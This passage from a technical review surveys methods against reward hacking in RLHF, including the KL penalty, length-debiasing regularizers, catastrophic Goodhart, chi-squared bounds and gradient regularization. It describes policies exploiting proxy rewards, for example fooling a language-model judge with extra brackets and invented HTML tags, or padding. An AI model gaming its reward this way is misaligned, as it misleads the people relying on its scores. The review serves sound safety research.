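Yang, Ding and colleagues tested GRM with proxies trained on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used the proxies to select the best of up to 405 responses. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 under GRM and by only 0.5 under ordinary training. In PPO, the gold reward started to fall early with the ordinary proxy but kept rising with GRM. When the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels, the gold reward still rose by more than 1.0 under GRM, without a marked decline. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset and belonged to the same Mistral family as the larger proxies, so this experiment could miss errors that the gold model and those proxies shared.

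Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested InfoRM in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by training four language models with PPO and asking GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses. With Llama 2, the InfoRM policy beat the policy from an ordinary reward model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.9%. On harmlessness prompts, it won on 63.6% and lost on 7.6%.

InfoRM lost much of its advantage on harmlessness when the ordinary reward model was combined with a KL penalty on the policy. InfoRM without a KL penalty won 34.9% of comparisons and lost 28.4% with Llama 2, and won 29.7% and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5. On helpfulness prompts it stayed well ahead, with 62.1% wins and 14.7% losses for Qwen2.5. A KL penalty can thus replace the bottleneck for some purposes but not others.

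The results for the Bayesian non-negative model are less consistent. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 67.5 to 75.0, while the other policy's rose only from 62.1 to 62.3. (The baseline averages they print, 62.8 and 55.7, don't match their individual scores.) Two benchmarks account for 94% of the first policy's gain. On one of them, the trivia test TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, which more likely reflects a change in how the policy gives its answers than new knowledge.

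Two experts also compared the policy's responses to 50 prompts before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the original in 31%. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the regularizer caused it, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

### Removing length from the score

*ODIN* (2024) describes a way to stop a reward model from favouring length for its own sake. The reward model has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Both contribute to the prediction of people's choices, but only the quality score is used to train the policy. With ρ for correlation and L for the number of tokens in the response, the loss is

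Bradley-Terry loss on (r_Q + r_L) + |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L) + |W_Q · W_L|.

The correlation terms push the length score to correlate with length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. The last term encourages the two scores to depend on different features, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two output layers.

Suppose A has 300 tokens, B 200 and C 100, and the network removes the linear relationship between score and length. The mean-centered scores 0.700, −0.147 and −0.553 become 0.074, −0.147 and 0.074. A and C now tie and B comes last, although people preferred A to C by 78 to 22. ODIN computes the correlations over batches with many prompts, so it wouldn't normally remove this much from one prompt's scores. But wherever quality and length rise together, removing the effect of length also removes some information about quality.

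The experiment used the language model Vicuna-7B and 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test set's pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy where people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
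| Accuracy overall | 70.1% | 69.2% |

Almost all the correlation with length disappeared, while overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Batch-wise sum-to-zero produced a similar tradeoff on RM-Bench, although it does not target length. At the same average response length, policies trained with ODIN's quality score won more of GPT-4's comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were also trained with a direct penalty on length.

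Reducing the correlation between score and length doesn't by itself make a reward model score content accurately. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the Bayesian non-negative model reduced this correlation from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Artefact or real preference?

People may choose a longer answer because it looks thorough at a glance, or because it contains an explanation they need. Similarly, a list can hide thin content or make instructions easier to follow. The labels are the same whichever reason applies. Accuracy on held-out human choices can't separate the reasons either, because those choices contain the same mixture. ODIN's small loss of accuracy could therefore mean that it removed a bias, a real preference, or some of each.

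ODIN's human study doesn't show how much length people want. Eight college students compared responses from policies with similar average lengths. Matching the lengths is a fair way to test whether content improved, but it prevents raters from showing their preferences about length. The guidelines also told them to consider "Efficiency and Brevity", which partly dictated how they should judge length. RM-Bench's hard pairs make the longer response worse by design, so they test whether a reward model can prefer the shorter response when it is better, but not how often it is better.

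A study could separate the explanations by varying length and content independently. Editors would write two longer versions of each answer, one padded with repetition and the other with a useful step or example added. Some people would choose between the versions quickly, as paid labelers often do, and others would choose after using the answers, for instance to complete a task. If people preferred padding only when they chose quickly, that preference would be an artefact and a regularizer should remove it. If people still preferred the version with the extra step after using the answers, a faithful reward should keep that preference, even though it correlates with length. A preference for padding that persisted after careful use would be harder to dismiss, even if the developers dislike padding.

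None of the experiments on batch-wise sum-to-zero, GRM, InfoRM, ODIN or the Bayesian non-negative model includes this comparison. A simpler check would be to train one policy with the ordinary reward and another with the length-corrected reward. The people who asked the questions would then compare the answers at their natural lengths, with no instructions about brevity. If they preferred the longer answers after using them, the correction would have removed something they valued.

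## What the KL penalty changes and what it leaves unprotected

Unlike the regularizers described so far, which change the reward model, the KL penalty leaves the learned scores alone and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Reward models are least reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on, and a policy that stays near the reference policy produces few of these. But the penalty also makes the best policy depend partly on how often the reference policy gives each answer, even when the reward model is perfectly faithful.

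### The best policy under the penalty

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected score gives only the top-scoring response to each prompt, so in the example it always answers A. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not raise the expected score.

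With the penalty, the best policy is the reweighted reference policy described earlier,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the resulting identity, which holds for any policy π:

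E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. In the example at β = 1, Z is 1.65 and the highest possible value is 0.501. The policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.857 from π*, which gives it the value of −0.357 calculated earlier.

| β | A | B | C | Expected score | KL from reference |
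|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.372 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.1% | 29.6% | 40.3% | 0.498 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 42.4% | 27.3% | 30.3% | 0.642 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 18.6% | 13.8% | 0.922 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 1.252 | 1.606 |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts. This reading distinguishes a wrong target π* from a failure of training to reach the target. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO failed to reach the target when it fell short of the predicted optimum.

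The penalty can't correct a wrong ranking. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under π* is their ratio under the reference policy times exp(score difference/β). If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the proxy scores the worse one higher, the worse one is more common than the better one under π* at every β, though a larger β makes the difference smaller.

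### How the reference policy enters the target

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, H(π), plus the average of log π_ref over the policy's responses. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The objective is therefore

E[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β · H(π).

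Training with the penalty thus amounts to training on a different reward, r + β log π_ref, plus a bonus for variety. At β = 1, this reward is −0.357 for A, −0.799 for B and −0.693 for C. C now ranks above B, although people preferred B to C by 60 to 40, because the reference policy produces C more often than B. This reversal happens whenever β exceeds 0.79. A still ranks first, but its margin over B falls from 0.847 to 0.442, which corresponds to a 61 to 39 preference instead of 70 to 30.

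The penalty therefore makes the reward less faithful, even if the reward model has no errors. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the policy's odds between two responses match people's odds for every pair only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives all responses equally often, which no language model does. If the reference policy almost never gives one of two responses, the trained policy may almost never give it either. The paper calls this extreme case preference collapse.

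The same study also shows why developers accept this bias. Its first alternative kept the entropy bonus but dropped the reference policy, so that the best policy would match people's odds exactly. With OPT-1.3B, a language model, the resulting text had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable the words are, and is low for natural text.) With Llama-2-7B, the difference was much smaller, with a perplexity of 7.15 without the reference policy and 5.48 under the KL penalty. The study's likely explanation is that nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that was not trained on such strings may score some of them well. The term β log π_ref rules out these strings, but it also carries over the old model's arbitrary tendencies.

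The penalty also affects how training slows down. Early RLHF systems subtracted β · (log π − log π_ref) from each response's score, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that some newer ones put the penalty in the training loss. When the penalty is subtracted from the score, the penalty on A grows as A becomes more common, and C receives a growing bonus as it becomes rarer. At the best policy for β = 1, all three adjusted scores equal 0.501, so the adjusted reward has zero variance and training has nothing left to improve.

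The KL penalty averages over the new policy's responses, so it is large when the policy adds responses that are unusual for the reference policy and small when it drops familiar ones. Suppose the reference policy uses a certain approach in 5% of its responses. Dropping that approach entirely adds −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, this lowers the objective by only 0.005. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this kind of loss in reasoning training, where policies collapsed onto a few shortcuts despite the penalty. KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses, rose much more than the penalized divergence.

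*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every response nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak, because at β = 0.1 the best policy in the example answers C only about once in 110,000 responses.

### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

The KL penalty acted like early stopping in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The policy and the reward model in these runs had 1.2 billion parameters each.

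With the penalty, however, the proxy reward was higher at a given KL divergence. The theory suggests that this happens because π* has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy. The penalty favors changes that raise the proxy reward most for the KL divergence they add, including changes that exploit the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

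Even if the penalty does no more than early stopping, it has a practical advantage because training levels off by itself at a distance that β controls. But choosing β well requires the same independent judgments of quality as choosing when to stop.

The benefit was larger in other experiments. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. For general instructions, they used reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. For grade-school mathematics, they used either a small language model as judge or a program that checked the answer and its format. The instruction rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response, and the mathematics rows show accuracy.

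| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
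| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped with both kinds of learned judgment and hurt, or made little difference, with the rule-based check. Its largest effect was with the language model judge. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, although the judge had the correct answer in front of it. (A penalty on the size of the gradient did better than the KL penalty in all seven rows.)

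Early stopping alone can't easily explain the gains on instructions, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs according to the win rate during training. Their disagreement with Gao and colleagues may come from the training algorithm. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. They observed that this implicit limit slowed the policy's drift and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that limit, so an explicit penalty could help more. The two studies also measured different things. Gao and colleagues compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence, while Ackermann and colleagues compared the final policies at the best penalty strength they found.

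*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a policy trained with a KL penalty can come close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough. If the reward is poor enough, a weak penalty may only delay failure. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, without checking whether their code was correct. A penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the collapse of the models' responses but didn't prevent it, and for most methods it hardly improved final accuracy.

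### When a few responses have enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are sometimes extreme. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), as it does for financial returns, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

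If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average proxy reward at any KL divergence above zero, however small. Suppose that a response scores above t with probability t^(−2), for every t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and one response in a million scores above 1,000. Now let a new policy give such responses with probability 0.001 and otherwise keep the reference policy's proportions. Its KL divergence is

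0.001 · log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059 nats.

Responses that score above 1,000 have an average score of 2,000, so the policy's average rises from about 2 to about 4. Rarer responses with higher scores raise the average even more per nat of KL divergence. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10^(−12) to 0.0001 adds about 200 to the average but only 0.0017 nats to the divergence.

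If these scores come from errors unrelated to quality, the responses are no better than average and the true value doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the first case, 999 of every 1,000 responses look just as they did before training, so a small KL divergence and a rising reward don't show that the policy has improved. The formula for π* also fails with this distribution because Z is infinite at every β, so no policy is optimal and the objective can rise without limit.

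The same gain requires much more KL divergence when the tails are light. If a score exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the average by 2 takes at least 0.90 nats, about 150 times as much as in the first case. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This agrees with the earlier result that independent noise reduces the gain in true value from optimization but doesn't turn it into a loss.

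Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value has a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every true value, but it has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A mediocre response is then over a million times as likely to score above 6 as an excellent response that deserves its score. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore returns mediocre responses, with a true value of at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at 0, but it is 1.)

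The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. A policy has to produce a one-in-a-million response before training can reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalized training, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might still raise the true value. They think failure is more likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Bounding the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but can distort the goal if the true value is heavy-tailed.

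Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that could be exploited with a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best text from the search 1% of the time would need a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. And since quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality.

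In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tails of a proxy's scores heavier by raising the scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the order of the responses stays the same. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. But larger scores also make a penalty with a fixed β weaker relative to the reward, so the heavier tails may not be the only cause of the collapse.

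The second experiment exploited a real weakness by feeding a policy's token numbers directly into a reward model with a different vocabulary, which made it easier to find nonsense that scored well. The scores became heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating rose and then fell despite the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF doesn't feed a reward model this way, but the result shows that a reward model with well-behaved scores on normal text can give extreme scores on other inputs.

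### Where developers drop the penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* still describes the penalty as a key part of RLHF, but several recipes for reasoning tasks have dropped it, mainly where a program can check the answer. One influential example is DAPO (2025), a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), DAPO has no penalty because moving away from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long reasoning, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

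Dropping the penalty lets the policy explore more freely and saves memory, because training no longer needs a copy of the reference policy. Dropping it is also less risky with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model, which can become less accurate when the policy's text changes. Ackermann and colleagues therefore warn against dropping it when training with reward models or language model judges.

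Even with a reliable checker, dropping the KL penalty can harm abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, training without the penalty gave better reasoning results at most training steps. But the model trained with the penalty consistently did better on general benchmarks, which suggests that training without it caused the model to lose some of its general abilities.

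Training can also reduce the variety of a policy's answers. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, all policies that give only correct answers have the same expected reward, whether they use many methods or repeat one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even a tiny KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy solved a problem correctly by one method 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, the restricted policy would keep the 3 to 1 ratio between them.

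Whether the KL penalty does more good than harm may depend on how good the initial model is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues from theory that the penalty preserves useful variety in a capable model but limits how much a weak one improves. The rule-based results of Ackermann and colleagues are consistent with this. With the penalty, the model that started at 3.0% accuracy scored about eight points lower than without it, while the one that started at 37.5% scored only half a point lower.

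In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), the researchers tried DAPO, which omits the KL penalty, then went back to GRPO, which includes it. Their model had to mark objects in an image before comparing their positions. It reached 94.7% accuracy with GRPO and 85.8% with DAPO, which led it to mark one object when the question needed two. The researchers suspect the missing penalty was the cause, but they didn't test it separately, and DAPO differs from GRPO in several other ways.

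## Penalties proposed in place of KL

The KL penalty increases with the policy's distance from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is accurate on the policy's outputs. Researchers have proposed alternatives that aim to restrain the policy mainly where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Nobody can observe the true reward during training, so each method relies on an assumption about where the errors are.

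### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Developers usually choose a proxy because it looks right for behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the reference policy's responses. The two rewards may differ by any amount on responses the reference policy rarely gives. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but self-driving cars trained on it block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

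The earlier proxy that scores C 1.5 too high doesn't meet the definition, because its correlation with the gold reward is −0.24. The proxy that gives the rare bad answer D a score of 10 meets it, with a correlation of 0.83, although training on that proxy at β = 1 ruins the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true improvement. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

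true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 2 · (1 − 0.866), or about 0.27 standard deviations. The bound falls to zero when χ² is about 1.33, and at a χ² of 2 it is −0.45, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so a gain of 1 requires a χ² of at least 1, and the largest true improvement this bound can guarantee for that gain is about 0.27.

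Maximizing the bound means training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so if r is correct, a policy that maximizes the bound can't be worse than the reference policy, but it may not be better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

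Chi-squared differs from KL mainly in how it treats rare responses. At β = 1, the KL-penalized policy in the example makes D 930 times as likely as before. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, 6.8, while χ² depends on the ratio itself. The table compares the best policies under the two penalties, with λ set according to the bound.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Expected gold reward |
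|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.372 |
| KL, β = 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 93.0% | 0.045 |
| KL, best possible β (2.3) | 26.9% | 28.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 0.451 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.316 | 88.2% | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 1.105 |

This example favors chi-squared because the proxy's only error is a huge one on a very rare response. The chi-squared policy also assigns zero probability to B and C, whereas the KL policy leaves every response some probability.

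The guarantee covers only light optimization. For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores, the bound is positive only if r exceeds 0.42 at n = 4, 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.93 at n = 100. Reinforcement learning usually goes much further, and the policies of Wolf and colleagues passed a KL divergence of 200 nats. Even at 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, because it is at least exp(KL) − 1. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward would then have to rise by 65 standard deviations for the bound to be positive.

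In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37, and unregularized training lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, training reached a true reward of 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs with different random seeds, which was 0.27. They chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

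The method did much better on tasks with many steps, where a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action in these tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy scored −72.6, and penalties on actions alone gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared. Penalties on situations and actions together gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Most of that gain came from tracking situations rather than replacing KL with chi-squared. The two ways of applying the penalty are the same for a chatbot's single answer, so this advantage would matter more for AI agents.

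### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. The true reward, in standard units, is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component uncorrelated with it. If the proxy gain is g, the uncorrelated component can fall by at most √(χ² − g²). The true gain is therefore at least

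r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.5 and g = 1, the sharper bound is 0.50 at χ² = 1, compared with 0.27 for the original, and −0.37 at χ² = 2, compared with −0.45. Both bounds are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so the sharper bound guarantees larger improvements, but only for policies that the original bound already guarantees will improve.

On the same kinds of tasks, including RLHF, the new method produced a better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with a competitive true reward. The better worst-case reward is unsurprising, since the new method trains on the worst case. A more useful finding is that Laidlaw and colleagues had undertrained the network that estimates how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the reference policy does. As a result, policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training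 the network longer made the original method more robust too.

Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For RLHF, that value was 0.4. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a reward model is accurate on responses resembling its own training data. The reference policy isn't necessarily the best guide to where the reward model is accurate, because the reward model may have learned from other text. The paper's reward model therefore has a second output that predicts the next token in its training data. A token is supported if this output gives it a probability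 above zero, and a response is supported only if all its tokens are.

Ordinary PPO trains a second network to estimate the future reward from each point in a response. Dai and colleagues' method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), replaces this estimate with the lowest possible value after an unsupported token. It doesn't change the scores for supported responses. In theory, training then converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens, even if that policy is far from the reference policy.

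To check the assumption, Dai and colleagues compared responses produced during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. The method therefore identifies responses on which the proxy is less reliable, although the proxy was still wrong about nearly a quarter of the supported pairs.

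The BSPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, trained against proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold reward kept rising with BSPO and ended higher than with any of the five alternatives tested. With a KL penalty, it started to fall at a smaller KL divergence than BSPO reached.

The main weakness is that BSPO checks responses one token at a time. A language model gives every token some probability, so the test needs a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000. An answer as rare as D would pass easily if it consisted of ten tokens with a probability of one half each. Flattery and padding also consist of ordinary tokens, so they could pass too. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a prompt unlike the training data may have no supported response.

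### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be fragile, so a small change in the policy's parameters would lose much of the reward, while a good policy sits at a flat optimum, where small changes have little effect on the reward. Their argument makes no assumption about which text the reward model scores reliably.

Their argument has three steps. Penalizing the size of the gradient favours flat optima in the space of parameters. At a flat optimum, the proxy reward also changes slowly between similar responses. Finally, if the true reward is smooth, similar responses deserve similar scores, so a large gap between them must be a proxy error. This last step gives a lower bound on the proxy's excess Bradley-Terry loss,

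excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(M))² · P.

P is the share of the policy's response pairs that are close together but differ by more than K in proxy score, and M is the largest possible difference in true reward between responses that close. If K is 2, M is 0.1 and P is 10%, the proxy's loss is at least 0.025 higher than the true reward's.

The proof assumes a smooth proxy, a smooth true reward and a Gaussian policy, which chooses points in a continuous space, such as the angle of a robot's joint. Language models choose discrete tokens, and the true reward can change abruptly when one changed digit makes a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they don't prove the result for text. They report that the gradient's size, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's loss fell together during training.

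To penalize the gradient, the method computes it on a set of sampled responses, moves the parameters a small step ε along it, and computes it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by ε, shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller. In a mathematics experiment, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds per step. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

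Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every comparison described earlier, even though it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. On general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of the time, against 52.8% with KL. With a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 67.8% accuracy in mathematics, against 55.5% with KL. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the instruction results, so those results can't reveal its own biases.

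Gradient regularization helped even when a program checked the answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with gradient regularization and to 54.8% with no penalty. With no penalty, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on easy questions held up. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

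Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out training converging to regions that are flat but wrong. Since the gradient also vanishes once a policy gives only one answer, a policy that always answers D gets no larger a penalty than one that always answers A. If such a region exists, a small gradient would be a misleading sign that training is going well. Gradient regularization also penalizes the large gradients that make early training fast, although this didn't visibly worsen the final results.

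### Moving the reference policy

Another way to loosen the KL penalty is to periodically replace its reference policy with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that these reference resets also lead to flatter optima. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank once the reward levelled off, so they trained past that point before resetting again. Resets therefore take many more training steps than the explicit penalty.

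Resets were tested on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The figures show how often this model scored the policy's summary higher than a human-written one.

| Policy | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
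| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On general instructions, resetting the reference did slightly better than keeping it fixed for the smallest of three policies and worse for the other two, so the benefit may depend on the task.

If training reached the best policy before every reset, resets would have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. In the example, one round at β = 1 raises A's share from 20% to 42.4%. A second round raises it to 67.6%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5, and ten rounds give the same result as one at β = 0.1. In the summarization experiment, however, lowering β didn't match the effect of resets, so Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the path of training. But with enough resets, nothing keeps the policy close to its original version.

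He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use both reference points at once. He and colleagues argue that PPO's KL penalty, which pulls toward the initial policy, and its limit on each update, which pulls toward the current one, increasingly conflict as the two policies drift apart. They replace both with one objective,

E[advantage] − β · (α · KL from the initial policy + (1 − α) · KL from the current policy),

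where a response's advantage is its score minus the current policy's average. They proved that this is the same as a single KL penalty toward a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), where π₀ is the initial policy and π_t the current one. An α of 1 gives the usual penalty, and an α of 0 amounts to a reset at every round.

For values in between, the reference moves but the policy stays anchored. If every round reached its best policy, training would settle at the policy that is optimal under an ordinary KL penalty of strength αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, A's share is 42.4% after one round and approaches 67.6%. The method therefore makes no new assumption about where the reward model is accurate. In the long run its target is no safer than that of a weaker KL penalty, so any advantage has to come from the path training takes to reach it.

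He and colleagues tested a PPO policy with both penalties on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness, using a large language model as the judge. It beat the initial policy 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. Their final method simplifies training by dropping reinforcement learning and fine-tuning the policy on its own responses, with more weight on those that have a high advantage and less on those that have become much more common since training began.

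### Down-weighting fragile signals

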